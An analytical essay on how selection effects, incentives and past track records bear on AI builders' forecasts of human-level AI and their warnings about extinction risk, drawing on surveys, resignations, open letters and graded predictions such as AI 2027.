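People who already expect rapid progress are more likely to take up AI research, according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, which uses "optimistic" to mean expecting human-level AI early, whether or not the result is good. People's forecasts depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their temperament and how they interpret the history of technology. If those other things also influence their choice of career, AI researchers will give earlier dates than a random group of people who had learned the same facts. Researchers who choose to specialise in AGI should give earlier dates still, for the same reason. This bias affects only forecasts that rely on personal judgement, but AI Impacts thinks most forecasts about AI do.

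AI Impacts estimated the size of this selection effect using public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about AI risk. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. People outside the field gave dates several decades later still. But the collection has only 41 predictions made since 2000, and only six of those come from people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

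AI Impacts treats these gaps as upper limits on the bias, because AGI researchers may also know something that others don't. Yet it concludes that predictions are probably too early "by roughly decades", which uses the upper limit as the estimate. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found a smaller gap when they surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. The median date for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs was 2040 among people at AGI conferences, 2048 among people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both the most-cited AI researchers and members of a Greek AI association.

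A simple model shows how large the bias could be. Suppose people's dates, before they learn anything technical, follow a bell curve centred on the right answer, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 years. If a share $p$ of them enter AI, their average date is too early by

$$\rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}.$$

Here $z$ is the point on a standard bell curve that cuts off the top share $p$, $\varphi(z)$ is the curve's height there, and $\rho$ is the correlation between optimism and whatever decides who enters. For the top tenth, $\varphi(z)/p$ is $0.1755/0.1=1.755$. If optimism alone decides who enters, $\rho$ is 1 and the group's dates are about 17.5 years too early before anyone looks at evidence. But people also choose AI because of salaries, talent or a good teacher. If that lowers $\rho$ to 0.3, the dates are about 5 years too early.

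| Share who enter AI | Years too early if optimism alone decides | Years too early if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 17.5 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 26.7 | 8.0 |

The model can also reproduce the gap in MIRI's collection. If AGI researchers are the most optimistic tenth of AI researchers, the other nine tenths give dates about two years too late. The two groups then differ by 19.5 years, although neither knows more. With a correlation of 0.3, selection produces a gap of about six years, so something else, possibly knowledge, would have to explain the other fourteen.

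Nobody seems to have measured these values. A university could measure them by asking first-year science students when they expect human-level AI, then recording who goes into the field. The first answers would show how widely expectations vary, and the students' later careers would show what share enter the field and how strongly entry correlates with those expectations. Asking everyone again after some years would show how much of the original leaning survives technical training. Researchers could also compare applicants who narrowly won a doctoral place in AI with those who narrowly missed one, since both groups wanted to enter the field but only one received the training.

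The science writer Ball (2026) claims in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Whether he is right depends on the size of the bias. Suppose a builder's greater knowledge cuts the random error in a forecast from 12 years to 8. A bias of 5 years would raise the builder's typical error to $\sqrt{5^2+8^2}\approx 9$ years, still less than the outsider's 12. A bias of 17.5 years would raise it to about 19, and Ball would be right. His claim therefore holds only if selection is strong, and the available data can't show whether it is strong or weak.

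### How worry sorts people into different jobs

People who expect AI to progress quickly should be over-represented throughout the field, but worry about risk can draw people into the field or keep them out. Some worried people refuse to build AI at all, which leaves ordinary research teams less worried than the population they came from. Others go into safety research because they are worried.

Imagine 10,000 graduates who could work in AI, of whom 2,000 think it could well cause a catastrophe. Suppose 5% of the unworried graduates and 2% of the worried ones take jobs making AI more capable, while 6% of the worried graduates and 0.25% of the unworried ones go into safety research.

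| Group | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Those making AI more capable | 40 | 400 | 9% |
| Safety researchers | 120 | 20 | 86% |

Nobody in this example changed their mind or learned anything at work. The wide gap Field measured between safety researchers and their colleagues could arise in the same way, so it doesn't show that doing safety research makes people more worried or that doing other research makes them less so. Averaging the two occupations wouldn't recover the original 20%, because the result would depend on how many people each one employs.

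The outsiders that listeners compare with builders may be a selected group too. A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI is very dangerous may leave general forecasting for safety work. The remaining forecasters will then look calmer as a group than if everyone had stayed.

### Who joins a frontier laboratory, and who stays

Participants in Field and colleagues' interviews pointed out that frontier companies attract strong believers. The beliefs that matter can differ between companies. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the pretraining researcher who resigned in September 2026, said Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. People who think AI is extremely dangerous have a good reason to join such a company if they also think careful people should build it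 first, and a good reason to stay away if they don't. If Coxon's description is fair, one would expect to find both beliefs among Anthropic's employees, even if working there had taught them nothing about either.

Similar reasoning affects who stays. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, he says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Both men are worried, and they seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether working inside a company helps.

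Even a moderate difference in departure rates can change a company's mix of opinions. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom are very worried. If 20% of the worried employees and 10% of the others leave each year, about 154 worried employees and 510 others remain after three years. The worried share has fallen from 30% to 23% without anyone changing their mind. New recruits could raise or lower that share.

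Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, offers some evidence against the idea that worried people mostly leave. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, senior staff may have learned something alarming, or founders and early employees, who would be senior by now, may have joined because they were already worried. Marks gave no figures, and a safety researcher probably talks about risk more often with colleagues who share his concerns.

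Former employees don't reveal much about the overall balance of opinion either. NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species* lists people who left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, including Jan Leike, who wrote in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Resignations in protest make news, but people who leave because the work is dull or the fears seem exaggerated usually go unnoticed. Heidy Khlaaf is a partial exception. A former OpenAI safety engineer, she is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she said that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and criticised predictions of extinction on those grounds.

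### Money, status and stigma

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them. A legal pause in development would probably make those shares less valuable, so employees have a financial reason to play down dangers that might justify one. But a company raising money benefits when people believe its product is immensely powerful, and a warning that the product could end humanity implies that it is. Critics can therefore attribute both reassuring and alarming statements to the same shareholdings.

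Anthropic's planned stock market flotation has encouraged suspicion that its employees' warnings are marketing. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* doubts that staff who talk of giving up their equity for humanity's sake will do it once the sale brings in billions. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. But years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. A flotation can affect who repeats a warning and when, but it can't have created a fear that was already common among AI researchers who answered such surveys.

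Anthropic intends to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. This is weak evidence of what its executives believe, because companies list even remote risks in investor disclosures, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue.

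Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has the opposite opinion and at least as much money at stake. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026) reports that he guaranteed a "0% chance" that AI will end the world and called predictions of extinction by 2030 exaggerated and irresponsible. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown could hurt its sales. Safety researchers also have an interest, because their funding and standing depend on others taking the danger seriously.

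It is easy to find a motive for any position, so finding one doesn't refute the position. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a deadly virus requires the right temperature, environment and order of assembly, and that the process fails if any part is wrong. Biologists can check this without knowing who pays Xing. Motive matters more when listeners have to take someone's word, for example about a private conversation or a hunch about the next model. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind seems to accept this. According to SMARTmania, she tells viewers of a filmed interview to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

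Pay can also buy silence. NDTV reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner turned down nearly $1 million in equity when he left OpenAI because he would not sign an agreement that barred him from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, also refused such terms. Outsiders can't tell whether someone who did sign was satisfied with the company or was as worried as those who refused but needed the money.

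AI companies seem to reward speed with status. Current and former employees told the makers of a filmed interview series that laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had found it increasingly hard to influence the technology's direction while she was there. Investors add to the pressure by rewarding progress. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models in September 2026, although OpenAI also held back a more powerful one.

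Academics told Field and colleagues that fear of ridicule has discouraged people in universities from expressing alarm about AI. That stigma may be weakening. In a summary of an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, Qureshi says technical safety research suffers less from low status than some related work, partly because pioneers such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. If more academics express concern, some of the increase will reflect weaker stigma rather than new evidence about AI.

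TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* points out that the companies asking governments to take more responsibility are often the ones pushing for a huge expansion of data centres. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another to slow down. Executives who warn about AI while continuing to build it may not believe their own warnings, or they may believe them but expect a less careful rival to continue if they stop. Both explanations fit this behaviour, so the behaviour alone can't show which is right.

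### Who speaks in public

People also choose whether to state their predictions publicly, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates reach the public more often than late ones. People tend to announce opinions they think others don't share, and someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason for urgency than someone who expects it in a hundred. The way people collect predictions can add to the bias. Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a computer can be mistaken for a person in conversation. MIRI's collection of predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's.

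Surveys should be less affected by this, since everyone gets the same question and the answers are usually anonymous. AI Impacts found that the median dates in public statements were less than a decade earlier than those in surveys. That is a rough estimate from old data, and it covers only dates, so warnings about catastrophe may spread differently.

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in a thread on X that drew tens of millions of views, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He said many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic used the words "endgame" and "crunch time", and that the consensus there was that the next year or two would decide humanity's fate. He told CNN that current models pose no risk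 of extinction, but that he feared a system that could improve itself faster than people could supervise it.

Coxon heard directly what his colleagues said to him, but he is a weaker source on what "the people building AI" believe in general, because even after three years at two companies he can have known only some of their staff. His expectation that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 is a forecast that depends on events no employee has seen. If he is right about the private conversations, senior staff understate their fear in public, which is a bias in the opposite direction from the one AI Impacts described for dates.

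Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models, IBTimes Australia reports, although Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he didn't say what anyone should do about the danger. A person can be right about a danger without having a remedy. Coxon gave up his job, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people are often wrong.

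Several serving employees soon supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that "Jacob is correct here", and within three days Zeteo had listed nine researchers who were giving warnings, Coxon included. One of them, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, wrote that speaking out might get him into more trouble. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, had written hours before Coxon's post that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. Clark's doubt is interesting because he is senior, still in his job and didn't claim to know the answer. But a list of people who chose to reply to a warning will include more who agree with it than a random sample of their colleagues would.

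The BBC looked for people who disagreed with the extinction warnings. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report, describes several who have worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Some responded to them with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fear was exaggerated because it came without details or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths.

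These responses contradict the idea that everyone who builds AI shares Coxon's fear, but they don't show that most builders reject it. Some of the mockery may not be disagreement. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding an AI safety research company, told the BBC that people joked partly because the warnings were so old. He said employees hadn't woken up the previous week and suddenly thought that AI would kill everyone. Someone who has long believed there is a 10% chance of disaster might also find the sudden panic funny. Mesazhi gives no probabilities from the people who laughed, so their estimates could be anywhere from zero to Hubinger's.

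Later in September Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, began publishing filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on frominside.ai. By the time SMARTmania reported on the project, Palisade had recorded 22 people and released 12 interviews. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the labs were racing one another "kind of blindfolded", and participants insisted that their fears were not marketing.

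Palisade admits its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed to take part had something they wanted to say, and safety staff are over-represented. The only person from Anthropic in the published series is Ladish, who no longer works there. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The interviews are good evidence that some technically skilled employees sincerely fear extinction, and they let viewers examine the reasons. But even if all 12 interviewees gave the same probability, the interviews couldn't show how common that opinion is at any of the companies.

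### What share of the staff signed?

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing AI development, has far more names. Its 1,171 signatories worked at frontier AI companies, but calculating the share who signed requires a count of everyone who could have. That count depends heavily on whether it includes sales and office staff or only researchers, and all of Google or only its AI laboratory. The totals below are illustrative. The last column shows how many employees would agree with the letter if only one in three of those who agreed had signed it.

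| Eligible employees | Share who signed | Share who agree, if a third of them signed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11.7% | 35% |
| 20,000 | 5.9% | 18% |
| 40,000 | 2.9% | 9% |

Many more employees may therefore agree with the letter than the small share who signed it. Some may have missed it, worried about their jobs, or supported slower development but disliked asking a government for help. Others will have read it and disagreed. Signing can be easier when a manager, or someone as senior as Pachocki, has already signed.

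The letter is also milder than Coxon's thread, so employees who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 50% could both have signed it. An anonymous poll of every researcher at one company, with a question about that probability and a published response rate, would reveal more about what the company's builders believe than another thousand signatures.

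## How well have builders predicted the course of their own field?

Even a perfect poll of AI builders would only show what they expect. To judge whether those expectations deserve extra weight, readers need to know how accurate earlier ones were, and AI research is old enough to have a long record of predictions.

### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast that doesn't say what will happen and by when. If it says both, and gives a probability, a common measure is the Brier score,

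$$B=(p-o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who said 90% gets 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25, so an average above that is worse than a shrug. The score also needs a comparison group that answered the same questions, because some years are harder to predict than others.

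Famous predictions are a poor sample of builders' forecasts. If 200 people each pick a year at random from the next twenty, about ten will be right, and journalists will interview those ten. People also often repeat the most embarrassing misses.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also recommends judging a prediction by its original wording, since people unconsciously misremember their own predictions as better than they were, and asking how convincing it looked at the time. To keep a famous name from influencing the verdict, the judge can imagine that the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber wrote the prediction.

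Armstrong and colleagues tested the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in a 1999 book. Nine volunteers judged 172 statements in random order and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". In his own reviews, Kurzweil had scored himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues find 42% impressive for such specific claims, but they credit his method of extending trends in computing more than his judgement, since he seemed to learn little from his misses.

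The same paper examines 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from 1950 to 2012. Excluding predicted dates after 2100, the experts' dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. If the experts had known something useful about the date, they should have agreed with one another more than the non-experts did, though a similar spread doesn't prove equal accuracy.

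### The Dartmouth proposal and its critic

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College working on artificial intelligence. They wanted to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer. Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer, and Shannon had founded information theory. Armstrong and colleagues consider the plan careful and well organised, and say it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. But Rochester's computer had only about nine kilobytes of memory, so the plan relied on an unstated assumption that a machine could do without most of the brain's processing.

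The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI when he attacked the field in *Alchemy and AI* (1965). He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, as earlier bursts of optimism had, and that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language and context. He was right, largely for the right reasons. But Armstrong and colleagues stress that people in 1965 had little reason to believe him over the experts. He went too far, however, in concluding that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines and that building them would eventually require something other than digital computers.

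When Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014, the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal were still unfinished, so Dreyfus looked like the better forecaster. Digital computers now hold conversations, translate, and write most of the code at some AI companies. The Dartmouth group was right about what digital machines could eventually do, but it judged how long that would take much less accurately, so Dreyfus was the better guide for the first few decades.

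### Misses in both directions

Three forecasts by early AI researchers were decades too early. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had built some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in *Computation* (1967) that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines.

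Minsky soon made the opposite mistake. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Seymour Papert proved that neural networks with a single trainable layer have severe limits. They also gave their "intuitive judgment" that networks with more layers would be "sterile", though they said researchers should check it. Every leading AI system now uses a network with many layers.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, told Wired in 2014 that a machine might need ten years to beat a top professional without a head start, but added that he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Coulom understood the existing programs as well as anyone, but a team with far more computing power was about to combine those programs' search methods with deep networks.

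Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiology is the best-known recent miss. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. In 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about timing but not direction. His defence has some merit, since AI support in a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose scans and carry out procedures. Hinton knew much more about image recognition than about the job, and a hospital that followed his advice would now be short of staff.

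Builders have also underestimated language models. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. They calculated that if the existing trend continued, a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters (adjustable weights) to solve 40% of the problems, and they concluded that the field probably needed new algorithms. In June 2022 a Google model with 540 billion parameters solved 50.3%. Google had trained it further on mathematical text, let it write out its reasoning and taken the most common of many answers. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that making models bigger was not a practical solution by itself, but their $10^{35}$ figure was a very poor guide to how soon models would succeed.

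In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun claimed that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Even a "GPT-5000", he said, would never learn this from text. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun had chosen the example himself and expected even much better models than these to fail on it. His mistake doesn't refute his wider view that language alone gives a machine a poor grasp of the physical world.

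Some of the builders' forecasts have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so listeners can't correct them by adding a fixed number of years.

### Bets on neural networks and on scale

In March 1995 Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, who both worked at Bell Labs, made two bets, each for a fancy dinner. Jackel bet that within five years people would understand why large neural networks worked as well as they did. Vapnik bet that within ten years nobody in his right mind would use networks essentially like those of 1995. Their colleague LeCun witnessed the bets. Jackel lost the first and Vapnik lost the second. Vapnik's statistical theory was among the most important in the field, and by 2005 his own methods were more fashionable than neural networks, but some people still used networks like those of 1995. The bets are a better test of prediction than later recollections because both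 men put their claims and dates in writing.

LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who continued to work on neural networks during those years, were eventually right about the method. How much foresight this took is harder to tell, because among many stubborn researchers with different ideas, some will turn out to be right. Doug Lenat worked on Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, from 1984 until his death in 2023, but it never succeeded on the scale of neural networks. The pioneers also didn't foresee the timing. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

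The researchers who bet on scale made more specific claims. In a 2014 conference talk, Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, said that success was guaranteed for anyone who trained a very big network on a big dataset. That claim was too vague to score, but it was a better guide to the next decade than most of what his colleagues were saying. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, published scaling laws for language models and correctly expected larger models to keep improving. But they also advised developers to put most of any extra computing power into bigger models. For ten times the computing power, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

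OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) contains some of the best evidence that builders can forecast their own work. The company accurately predicted the model's final error from smaller training runs that used up to 10,000 times less computing power. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI registered these forecasts before training finished. The programming forecasts were close for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. An outsider could not have made these forecasts without results from the smaller runs.

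Armstrong and colleagues argue that progress is much easier to predict when it comes from "grind", meaning hard work and resources, than when it needs new insight. Training the next model in a series is mostly grind, which is why builders forecast it well.

### Recent claims by company leaders

On 10 March 2025 Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole industry's, the forecast was almost certainly wrong. A study of American Python code on GitHub, cited by Fortune in January 2026, put AI's share at about 29%, and even twice that share would be far below 90%.

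Amodei's forecast was more accurate for his own company, though it came true late there too. He claimed in October 2025 that it had already come true inside Anthropic, but the company's figure for May 2026 was only "more than 80%" of merged code. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that the share was above 90% by November 2026, twenty months after he made the prediction. The October claim may have counted code differently, but the discrepancy is another reason not to let forecasters judge their own predictions. Still, anyone who heard his forecast and expected AI to write most of Anthropic's code within two years would have been right.

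OpenAI's leaders announced in October 2025 that they aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met this goal by its own measurements. By "intern" it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. The announcement shows that OpenAI can plan a year ahead, but it isn't an independent test of the company's ability to forecast, because OpenAI controlled the research effort and decided what counted as success.

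Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. In July 2026 he said that AI agents were progressing more slowly than he had expected. During the same period, Anthropic reported that it was automating its research faster and faster. Meta's own agents may have been weaker, or Zuckerberg may have started with higher hopes. Either way, these executives saw the field differently even though they all had access to a leading laboratory.

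### What researchers expected of particular tasks

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing famous predictions, because they record every respondent's answer before the outcome. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. In the later rounds, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it. Some of the 2016 forecasts can now be compared with events.

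| Task | 50% date in the 2016 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | About 2020 | A program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | About 2022 | Researchers still placed it in the future in 2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Chatbots wrote passable essays by early 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best student had 90 |

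Researchers predicted progress in poker well, but they were too optimistic about laundry and a quarter of a century too pessimistic about the mathematics competition. DeepSeek's model worked on an already published exam paper with a great deal of computing power, but these differences from a student's conditions can't explain an error of this size. Averaging the errors across tasks would hide that they went in opposite directions.

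Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in early 2023 and found them fairly good overall. By his count, the researchers had expected nine of the tasks to be done by then, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21, modestly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every task a 50% chance. It would have been worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner or later. These results suggest that builders as a group were roughly right about the overall speed of progress for the first seven years, but often wrong about which abilities would come first.

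Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 of the same tasks across survey rounds and found that researchers' expected dates had moved later for 15 and earlier for three. Between 2022 and 2023 the trend reversed, with 21 of 32 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Some of the new dates were odd because the survey still asked about tasks that AI could arguably already do. The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to the answers start at the time of the survey, so they can't give a date in the past. This makes it harder to tell whether researchers had noticed what existing systems could do.

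The 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that AI could build a whole payment-processing website by 2028. Coding agents were already doing comparable work by 2026. Although the researchers had adjusted their expectations after ChatGPT, they apparently still underestimated its successors, at least in programming.

### Contests with generalists

These surveys don't show whether builders predict better than other people, because only builders answered them. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, tested other forecasters in August 2021. He paid people on the prediction site Hypermind, most of them generalists, to predict the best scores on several AI benchmarks. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and they expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. It reached 50.3% by June 2022, so nearly four years of expected progress happened in less than one. On the multi-subject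 test MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the best model got 67.5%.

The generalists underestimated progress, but Steinhardt wrote in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that he had expected even slower progress, and he thought the typical machine learning researcher expected less than he did. He had helped create MATH and calculate its figure of $10^{35}$ parameters, so he knew the benchmark about as well as anyone.

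Steinhardt did much better in the next round, evidently having learned from the first year. When he compared predictions for June 2023, he found that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, and that Hypermind's forecasters had done worst, mainly because they had again underestimated scores on MMLU. But Steinhardt is only one researcher, and he was already running forecasting contests, so his record can't represent his profession's.

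A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, took place in 2022 and is described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Superforecasters and specialists in various dangers made predictions, argued with each other and were rewarded for accuracy and persuasion. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI and expected too much of climate technology.

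The specialists had an advantage in forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
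| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave each outcome between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. Better language models contributed to all four outcomes, so the results are much weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. The superforecasters also underestimated costs. According to Astral Codex Ten, their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while a 2023 leak put GPT-4's cost at $63 million.

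This was not clearly a win for builders, because Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, had noticed no specialist with much expertise in machine learning. The specialists' advantage may have come from taking recent progress seriously. McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters suspected another round of hype, like earlier ones that had ended in disappointment, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The rule of thumb that AI is always overhyped had worked for decades but failed shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

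More recent evidence also suggests that experts expect too little progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Only some of the panel were builders, so the finding applies to experts in general. METR's trial of AI coding tools is one of the few forecasting comparisons with a separate group of builders, and they predicted no better than economists.

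### AI 2027, graded

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They come mostly from forecasting, which makes them an interesting comparison with builders. Lifland is a superforecaster who ranked first in an initiative run by RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, but on its policy team. A year before OpenAI hired him, and without any inside access, he published *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), one of the best medium-range forecasts in the field. Astral Codex Ten says it would pass for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. People remember the forecast because it was so good, but luck is a poor explanation for its success because it was longer and more detailed than most famous hits.

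In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. AI's effect on the speed of software research was behind schedule, and the leading American companies were closer together than the scenario had assumed.

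The 65% figure is an average by category, which the authors preferred because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The authors graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction and its result so that others could check.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI later abandoned, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It was one of the forecast's bigger misses, as the score rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. But faulty problems in the test limited scores to about 84%, slightly below the prediction, so part of the apparent slowness came from the test.

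Since publishing the scenario, the authors have changed their own dates several times.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario with fully automated coding in 2027; the authors' own estimates were somewhat later |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coding in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
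| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The second row comes from Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian, which quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates forward. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed but that they were somewhat more confident in them. The last two rows concern a harder milestone than automated coding, the superhuman AI researcher. An AI meets this milestone once a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

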